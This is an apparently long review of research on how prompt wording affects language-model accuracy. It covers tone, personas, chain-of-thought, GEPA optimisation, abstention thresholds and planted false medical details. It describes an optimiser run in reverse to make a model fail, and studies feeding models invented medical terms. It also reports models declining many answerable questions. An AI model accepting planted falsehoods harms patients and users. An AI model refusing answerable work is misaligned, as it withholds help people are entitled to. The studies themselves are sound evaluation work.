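Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested tone on somewhat newer models as well as GPT-4o. They asked four models 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, in seven tones, and ran everything ten times. The flattering prompts praised the model as never wrong, and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The table shows average accuracy for four of the tones.

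| | Neutral | Polite | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9% | 73.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered the scores of three of the models and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions. The gain is statistically significant, but the test compared ten runs of the same 570 questions, so it shows only that the gain recurs on those questions. Flash-Lite gave almost identical answers on every run, so the ten points it lost when flattered were systematic errors.

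Tone again had larger effects in some subjects than on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied significantly with tone in 39 of the 57 subjects, and by 18 to 23 points in the most sensitive ones, which included law and formal logic. But each subject had only ten questions, so a 20-point swing is a difference of two questions.

An earlier result by the same researchers shows how misleading a small test can be. On 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, which suggested that rudeness helps. In a 50-question test they ran in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that most effects of tone on three other models were not significant and shrank when results were pooled across subjects. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which covers English, Hindi and Spanish, reports effects that depend on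 both the language and the model.

Promised rewards had no measurable effect on accuracy in the broadest test. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times under five prompts. Some prompts offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, some ruled out any payment, and some told the model it was a human participant. Average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6% across the prompts.

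For most model-task pairs, the bonus changed accuracy by no more than ten percentage points (two answers in 20), with no consistent direction. Each run used a newly generated puzzle, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus would help with one puzzle and hurt with another.

Belotti and colleagues attribute the result to a model having no effort to adjust. That explanation is too strong for reasoning models, which can write more or less before they answer. But the researchers had already set reasoning effort to high where they could and capped replies at 2,048 tokens, so a promised bonus could have lengthened the reasoning only a little.

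### Expert personas

Telling a model that it is an expert has not reliably improved factual answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested personas on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Overall, the models did no better with a persona than without one, and the effect of any particular persona was largely random. Those models are now old, but a newer paper, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU and that longer descriptions of the expert lowered it more.

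The same experiments suggest why people keep recommending personas. On open-ended tasks, where another model graded the responses out of ten, personas raised the scores in five of eight categories. An email asking a supervisor for feedback scored 9 instead of 7 when the model had a writer's persona. A scientific persona also raised scores, because it led the model to use a structured layout that the grader scored more highly. A persona can therefore be a sensible way to ask for a certain style, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, however, with some work reporting better reasoning.

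### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Writing out reasoning before answering improves accuracy on mathematics, often by a lot. Whether asking a model to do this helps depends on what it would have done unasked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* on 36 models, with up to 24 prompt templates for each.

The researchers compared step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the model's reply and cut the reply off 16 tokens later, which left no room for reasoning. Many models ignored the request. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", 29 open models wrote long answers a third of the time.

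Those long answers often contained reasoning. On competition mathematics, 38% of the open models' long answers were correct. On the same questions, the models got 18% right when forced to answer immediately and 47% right when asked to reason step by step.

For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, the measured benefit of asking for step-by-step reasoning depended heavily on the comparison. With the model's reasoning mode off, the prompt raised accuracy on 398 mathematics problems by 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 points over requested ones. When an answer was requested rather than forced, the model wrote a long one 79% of the time. If those long answers were as good as step-by-step ones, the prompt could improve only the other 21%, for an expected gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed.

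The request therefore helps little when a model already reasons. Consistent with this, Claude gained one point from it in Brittlebench. Flagship models from three leading developers now reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. The benefit also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain over a direct answer was only 0.7 points.

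Another popular technique, showing the model some solved examples, can reduce reasoning. On school mathematics problems, five examples that gave only the answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average when the models could write freely. The models followed the pattern of the examples and almost stopped reasoning, with long answers falling from 44% to 4%. When the models had to give a short answer, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

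### How an optimiser searches for a better prompt

A person can try only a few wordings. Automatic optimisers try many and keep those that score best, so they give prompting its best chance. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that rewrites a model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. It needs a collection of tasks and a program that can score the answers, and it works as follows:

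1. GEPA scores a simple starting prompt on a set of tasks that it reserves for comparing prompts.
2. It picks one of the prompts it has kept and runs it on a small batch of other tasks. It records the model's reasoning and answers, along with any comments from the scoring program, such as the error message from code that failed to run.
3. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
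4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, GEPA keeps the prompt and scores it on the reserved tasks. Otherwise it discards the revision.
5. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its allowance of runs, then returns the prompt with the highest average on the reserved tasks.

In step 2, GEPA sometimes revises a prompt with a lower average, because always revising the one with the best average tends to get stuck. Suppose prompt A solves reserved tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA sets C aside because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks A three times as often as B, because A leads on three tasks and B on one. GEPA keeps B despite its poor average because B's instructions may contain something that A lacks.

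The systems that GEPA improved include one that answers HotpotQA questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. The final prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

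The next table gives the scores of GPT-4.1 mini on new tasks. The last column shows its scores with prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model.

| | Starting prompt | Tuned on GPT-4.1 mini | Tuned on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
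| PUPA (protecting private details) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

These are large gains for a change of instructions. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat a standard method of further training on five of the six tasks. However, over two-fifths of GPT-4.1 mini's total gain came from HotpotQA, where the better prompt helped the system find more of the right documents. The prompt there changed the information the model received as well as the wording of its instructions.

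### Errors that remain under the best prompt found

GEPA closed about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4.1 mini's average score and a perfect score. The starting prompts were very short, so a careful person might have made some of the same improvements by hand.

Gains were smaller on a task that needed less explaining. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried GEPA and five other optimisers on eight models. Each prompt gave the position and a list of the legal moves, and the starting instruction was to find the single best move. The optimisers worked with 559 puzzles, and the researchers tested the resulting prompts on 559 others, repeating each combination three times.

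The largest gain was 7.6 points, which took Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved. With GEPA, the same model gained less than a point. Three other models improved significantly, by about two points each. The remaining four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no significant gain with any optimiser. One optimiser that adds solved examples cut Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%, perhaps because the examples discouraged reasoning, as they did in Ariel's experiment.

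Qwen3.8 27B's best prompt raised its total score but lowered its score on medium-difficulty puzzles by 0.8 points. Lesort's group also had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from each of ten starting positions. The average quality of their moves did not change significantly, so the improvement on puzzles did not clearly carry over to play.

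Agrawal and colleagues also ran their optimiser in reverse to find additions to the prompt that would make GPT-5 mini fail without changing the task. The resulting prompt included a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and cut the model's accuracy on the AIME problems from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model had copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of replacing it with its answer. As with the unreadable answers in Brittlebench, this does not show that the model could no longer solve the problems.

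### Whether a tuned prompt works elsewhere

The prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for those tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. The Qwen3 8B prompts also beat the prompts that three rival optimisers had tuned on GPT-4.1 mini. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read images. Prompts tuned on each of three other models beat the prompt that a rival method had tuned on the target model.

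Other tests of moving prompts between models were less favourable. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving an optimised prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that gains were largest on the model used for tuning and usually smaller, sometimes negative, on others. In *APO-DD* (2026), some tuned prompts did worse on the new model than the untuned starting prompt. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 transfers between models, of which 31 helped and 16 hurt. The prompt that gave Flash-Lite its largest gain lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

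A plausible explanation is that instructions that explain the task, such as the advice on what to search for in HotpotQA, help any model that can follow them, while instructions that compensate for one model's tendencies can cause errors in another. An optimiser that selects instructions only by score does not distinguish between the two kinds.

Users might want to share a prompt for grading essays. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three levels of detail about the marking criteria, three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of arriving at a mark.

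The level of detail in the marking criteria explained 57% of the variation between prompts for Gemini but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude. The method of arriving at a mark mattered most for those two models, and information about the spread of marks also had an effect for Claude. Gemini's best prompt included the full marking criteria for one university but left them out for another.

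At the first of these universities, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks out of 100, and the worst had a typical error of 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. The gap between best and worst overstates the effect of the prompt, because the best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude. Corsi and colleagues also picked the best and worst prompts on the same 50 or so essays that they used to measure the gap, so some of the gap is luck. The evidence that the three models respond to different parts of a prompt is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of writing one.

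Prompts for models that grade other models' answers have the same problem. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models an original grading prompt and four rewordings for each kind of grading, across 12 datasets. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of the same prompt but 0.24 across the rewordings. People given the same rewordings reached 0.80.

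On one set of factual questions, the rewordings changed which model ranked first. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and another model from first to fourth. On one set of conversations, the rankings did not change. No wording was best on all three datasets with human grades, and even the best wording's correlation with those grades was at most 0.02 higher than the original's.

Averaging the grades from all five wordings helped more, raising the correlation with human grades from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on another and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the third. Subasic and colleagues did not compare this with averaging five runs of a single prompt at a higher temperature, so some of the improvement may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording.

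## Instructions to say when the answer is not known

Besides using the techniques in the last section to get more right answers, people can reduce wrong answers by telling the model to say when it doesn't know. This instruction can make the model answer less often or choose better which questions to answer. Either change reduces errors, but a model that simply answers less often also withholds right answers.

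### Counting right answers, errors and abstentions

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers all of them, and gets 60 right. The table shows three possible results when a user adds an instruction to abstain if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Abstains at random | 36 | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| Abstains mostly where it would be wrong | 55 | 5 | 40 | 8% |
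| Abstains almost always | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0% |

If the model abstains at random, errors fall from 40 to 24, but the user also loses 24 right answers, and each remaining answer is as likely to be wrong as before. A developer could still truthfully report a 40% cut in hallucinations. A model that abstains on the same number of questions but chooses them well avoids 35 errors and loses only five right answers. The model in the last row makes no errors but is nearly useless.

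*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model chooses when to abstain by letting it abstain, then making it guess at the questions it declined. The score is the share of questions it abstained on among those it would get wrong, minus the share among those it would get right. A model that abstains on 40% of questions at random scores 40% − 40%, or zero. The model that chooses well scores 88% − 8%, or about 79 points (the percentages are rounded), and the one that almost always abstains scores 100% − 92%, or 8.

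No row has more than 60 right answers, because letting a model abstain doesn't give it any new facts. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Confidence thresholds and penalties

A prompt can state that cost. Kalai and colleagues, who argue that ordinary tests reward guessing, propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. (Their 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip for 3.)

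If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining earns zero, so answering is the better choice only when this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t, which doesn't change the sign, gives

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

The result is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses an average of 0.6 points.

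Other scoring rules lead to the same choice. A rule can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so that the model only has to compare p, its chance of being right, with t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. It cautions that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows p.

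A model can score better under such a rule without choosing well which questions to skip. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the model in the example that answers everything scores 60 − 360 = −300. If it abstained on 40 questions at random, its score would rise to −180 on average. If it abstained on every question, it would score zero.

### Stating payoffs in the prompt

In Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, the prompt states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only if p is above 70%. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, including making no assumptions without evidence. The payoffs are only described in the prompt, and the model is not trained on them.

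The researchers tested the method on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They compared the method with a prompt that had no extra instruction and with one that simply told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The table gives their results per 100 questions, with some rounding.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No extra instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 |
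| | Plain instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No extra instruction | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| | Plain instruction | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | No extra instruction | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| | Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

The same plain instruction made Gemini decline 30% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 71% and Llama nearly all of them. For GPT-5 mini, it removed most of the errors and half of the right answers, while the I-CALM prompt kept more of both. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two prompts are about equally good for this model. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the plain instruction is clearly better.

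On the measure of how well a model chooses when to abstain, I-CALM scored 44 points for GPT-5 mini, 38 for Gemini and 49 for Llama. The plain instruction scored 34, 31 and 1. The models were therefore abstaining selectively, though far from perfectly. Zong and colleagues also tried having a program reject the answers with the lowest stated confidence, keeping as many as I-CALM did. This worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini and worse for the other two.

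I-CALM did poorly by the payoffs in its own prompt. A model that declined every question would earn 40 points per 100 questions. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini earned 34, Gemini 37 and Llama 21. Their answers were right 65%, 68% and 49% of the time, all below the 70% needed to make answering worthwhile. Zong and colleagues use the payoffs to shift behaviour, and few users would prefer a model that never answers, but the models evidently weren't using the payoffs to calculate when to answer.

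Tests with more extreme scoring confirmed this. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. GPT-5 mini abstained on 47% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, compared with 48% when the penalty was 1 point. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned only 1, it should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of giving.

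With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. Without the request to state its confidence, it answered only 25% and chose less well which questions to answer. It answered 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles, with more errors among its answers in both cases.

### Whether models respond to the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguishes three requirements for following a confidence threshold. The model must have the option to abstain, it must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with the threshold. An instruction can raise the abstention rate by meeting only the first requirement.

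Moon used short factual questions to test 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the form of Kalai's rule that gives t points for abstaining. The next table shows how often the models abstained, on average, under different wordings. Every prompt that stated a threshold set it at 75%.

| Wording | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The rule alone | 20% |
| The rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
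| The rule restated as penalties | 24% |
| First paraphrase of the rule | 35% |
| Second paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| The rule, plus a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
| No rule, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if that is the case | 55% |

Raising the threshold did not make models abstain more. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, though abstention was already above 90% and had little room to rise. Without the line, a higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On average, models answered 13.5% of the questions at a stricter threshold after declining them at a more lenient one, and one version of one model did so on 40%. This pattern is inconsistent with a model having any fixed estimate of its chance of being right.

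Moon then showed the models their own answers, supplied a probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt gave the same numbers without a real question or answer.

Larger models respond more, but still not as the rule requires. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested for the Nature version of their paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored lower than a program that always abstains would have. Moon reports a mixed picture from other studies:

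- Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.
- In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty grew. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold afterwards to the confidence that the models had stated.
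- Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models penalties of up to 100 points on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The penalties changed abstention only partly.

Developers can try to train models to follow a confidence threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to over 93%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first single model that learned to follow different targets stated in the prompt. If that result extends to commercial assistants, users could say in the prompt how to balance wrong answers against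 unanswered questions, but only because developers had trained the model to follow such instructions.

### Tests that mostly reward abstaining

Some experiments have found much larger benefits from a simple instruction. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most with accompanying text. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of them, GPT-4o mini on 38% and GPT-3.5 on 50%. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut these rates to 0%, 0% and 6%.

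Only ten of the 50 questions had an answer in the text. The right response to the other 40 was to abstain, because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the prompt pressed the model to answer without evidence. A program that always abstained would have given no wrong answers and scored 80% for accuracy, more than any of the models scored without the instruction.

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each scored 98%, and each declined only one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as a 10% rate of excessive caution, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

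The instruction was most useful when two sources disagreed. GPT-4o mini picked one source's answer on all ten such questions without the instruction and abstained on all of them with it. Hintsanen also tried a program that blocked answers when repeated attempts gave different answers, when rewording the question changed the answer, or when the answer shared little wording with the text. The program let through seven of the ten answers because the model kept choosing the same source and its answers looked stable and well supported.

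In a further test, Hintsanen asked 100 questions with no accompanying text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. The two GPT-4o models abstained every time, while GPT-3.5 abstained on 62 questions. The test measures how well models obey an instruction to rely only on supplied evidence, which matters for a system that answers from documents, but not whether they can tell what they know.

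Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, ran a similar test for robots. They showed models a photograph and a request, and asked what they would do as the robot. The requests included fetching an object that wasn't there, putting a keyboard inside a cup, and moving "the wooden block" when there were several. None of the six main models abstained on more than 39% of the 6,069 requests. GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was choosing one of several possible objects without asking which the user meant.

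The researchers then told two models that they could abstain and explained when they should. They tried this on 1,000 of the requests, along with a prompt that gave worked examples.

| | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The table gives the share of requests on which the models abstained. A robot should decline all of these requests, so one that refused everything would score 100%, and the test doesn't measure how many useful tasks the instruction would have prevented. The instruction told the models to carry out clear and feasible requests, but Yeke and colleagues didn't test whether they would.

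The instruction also covered all eight kinds of faulty request in the test, such as contradictory demands and objects that aren't visible, so it gave the models a list of what to look for as well as permission to abstain. A developer who knows what can go wrong can write such a list, but the result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has anticipated.

Unlike the instruction, more reasoning lowered the abstention rate. Under the original prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the requests without reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to devise workarounds. They say this is consistent with earlier tests, including AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle unanswerable questions in text. Reasoning settings that improve accuracy on solvable problems may therefore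 make a model more likely to attempt impossible ones.

### Models that abstain without being told to

Some models decline many questions without being instructed to. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to write about 200 words on randomly chosen people, businesses, paintings and other subjects, including three specific facts about each. The prompt didn't mention abstaining. Software first checked whether each response matched a description of the subject, and its results agreed with human judgements 79% of the time. Only responses that passed had their three facts checked. The table gives results from the first check for five of the models.

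| | Abstained | Share of other responses that didn't match the subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 13% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% |

GPT-oss-20b declined more questions than any other model, yet half of its remaining responses didn't match the subject. GPT-5 mini declined almost as many, but only 8% of its remaining responses didn't match. GPT-5 had about the same mismatch rate as GPT-5 mini but declined far fewer questions, probably because it has more factual knowledge.

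Robertson and colleagues consider abstention rates near 50% excessive. Their test doesn't measure how many of the refusals were needless, because it didn't make the models guess at the questions they declined. A comparison of two small models suggests that a model can sometimes abstain without losing many correct responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the subject in 38.8% of their responses, but Llama abstained on 31% of the questions, while Gemma abstained on 3% and gave wrong responses to most of the others.

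How often a model abstains also varies with the task. When neither prompt mentioned abstaining, GPT-5 mini declined to answer half of Robertson's questions but only 3% of Zong's. The questions differed in both subject and form, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. A developer who adds "say if you don't know" to a prompt can't predict its effect from another model's results, or even from the same model's results on a different task.

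### What models can tell about their own knowledge

An instruction can make a model abstain selectively only if the model has some information about which of its answers are likely to be right. Kumaran and colleagues found such information in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. They measured the model's confidence in its answers and then gave it the option to abstain. In 1,000 trials, it abstained more often when its confidence had been lower. When the prompt gave no confidence threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%.

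When the prompt did state a threshold, whether Gemma abstained depended on both the threshold and its own confidence, but too little on its confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. Moon reports that Kumaran and colleagues also showed, in one model, that confidence helps cause abstention.

The outputs of Moon's small models also contained useful information, even though the models ignored the threshold. Moon made them answer every question, then asked in a new conversation whether each answer was correct and recorded the probability they gave to "True". A separate program used questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimated chance that the answer was right, and kept only answers whose estimate exceeded the threshold. The table compares the program with the instruction that included the "I abstain"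 line.

| Threshold | Answered with the instruction | Accuracy of those answers | Answered with the program | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At the 50% threshold, the program scored about 18 points per 100 questions under Kalai's scoring rule, compared with 5 for the instruction. Most of the gain probably came from answering more questions, because Moon found no clear difference in how well the two methods chose which questions to answer when they answered the same number. At the higher thresholds, the two methods had similar scores.

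The program also needs suitable questions to learn from. When Moon adjusted it on general trivia and applied it to PopQA's more obscure questions at a threshold of 75%, the program scored lower than both the instruction and abstaining every time.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. It examines the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppress them and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, as with Michael Batkin, they stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model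 replied that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. An instruction to abstain when unsure may do little then, because the signal that normally makes the model abstain is already suppressed.

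Robertson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The larger commercial models they tested usually described the right subject, but about 40% of these models' responses omitted exactly one of the three requested facts or got it wrong.

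## False details planted in medical cases

A prompt can contain a mistake. A doctor might mistype the name of a test or copy an error from an old record, and a model that accepts the mistake may base its whole answer on it. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, planted such mistakes in prompts. They then compared two remedies, adding a cautionary instruction and setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness.

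### A caution compared with temperature zero

Doctors wrote 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, each containing one invented test, sign or disease. Examples in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* include a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The team gave the cases to six models. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or didn't mention it.

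At default settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%, and Distilled-DeepSeek the highest, at more than 80%. When the team added one line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Lowering the temperature had "no real impact".

In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says the warning cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's error rate fell by more than that, but the average across all six models fell by only a third. The other five models must have averaged about 69% without the warning and 48% with it.

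The result suggests that the models were often more likely to accept an invented detail than to question it, which would make many of these errors systematic. Otherwise, a temperature of zero would have removed most of them. The result doesn't show that each answer was stable. Suppose a model accepts the invented detail on 90% of runs in 200 of the cases and on 20% of runs in the other 100. On average, it makes 180 + 20 = 200 errors. If a temperature of zero makes it give its more common response every time, apart from small rounding effects, it accepts the detail in all of the first 200 cases and none of the others. The total is still 200 errors, but 20 have disappeared and 20 new ones have replaced them.

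The warning reduced the total number of errors by making the models more likely to express doubt. It didn't identify the false detail, so the models must already have had some information that distinguished invented terms from real ones. That information may have come from internal features like those Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. These errors depended on the prompt's wording and not on randomness, which favours the defenders of prompting. But even with the warning, the average model accepted the invented detail in more than two cases in five.

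One could also fairly say that bad prompts caused all of the errors, because every prompt contained a falsehood. Deleting the invented term would have fixed the prompt, but a doctor who had copied it by accident wouldn't know to delete it.

Because every case contained an invented detail, a model that doubted every test and disease would have got a perfect score. Like Yeke and colleagues' results with robot requests, these results can't show how often the warning would make a model question something real. The scoring was also lenient towards answers that left out the invented detail, even though they wouldn't alert a doctor to the mistake.

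### Later tests of planted details

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, but its newer model GPT-5 was not safer by default. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a reduction of 88%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. A user who tested only the default prompt would therefore have picked GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 made fewer errors with the warning. GPT-5 has since been replaced too, and the difference between these two models from one company is a reason not to assume that either model's results apply to its successors.

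The Mount Sinai team has also planted false advice in real hospital discharge notes. One note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). Across more than a million prompts, nine models often repeated such advice. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one of the researchers concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

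In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models at temperature zero. Forty-five of the questions named something that doesn't exist, such as an invented brand of bracket. Overall, 89.8% of the answers contained a hallucination, but most of the hallucinations were citations that the researchers could not verify. Only 13% of the answers contained an error that could have changed a patient's treatment.

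Neither figure is the rate at which models accepted the inventions, which the full results show was at least 44%. In 98 of the 225 answers to the 45 questions, a model wrote at length about an invented product or device without expressing any doubt. Like the Mount Sinai result, this shows that setting the temperature to zero does not protect against a false premise. The errors that could affect treatment also clustered strongly on the same questions, whichever model answered. Some of this clustering follows from the scoring rules, which allowed an invented treatment to be recorded only when the question contained an invention.

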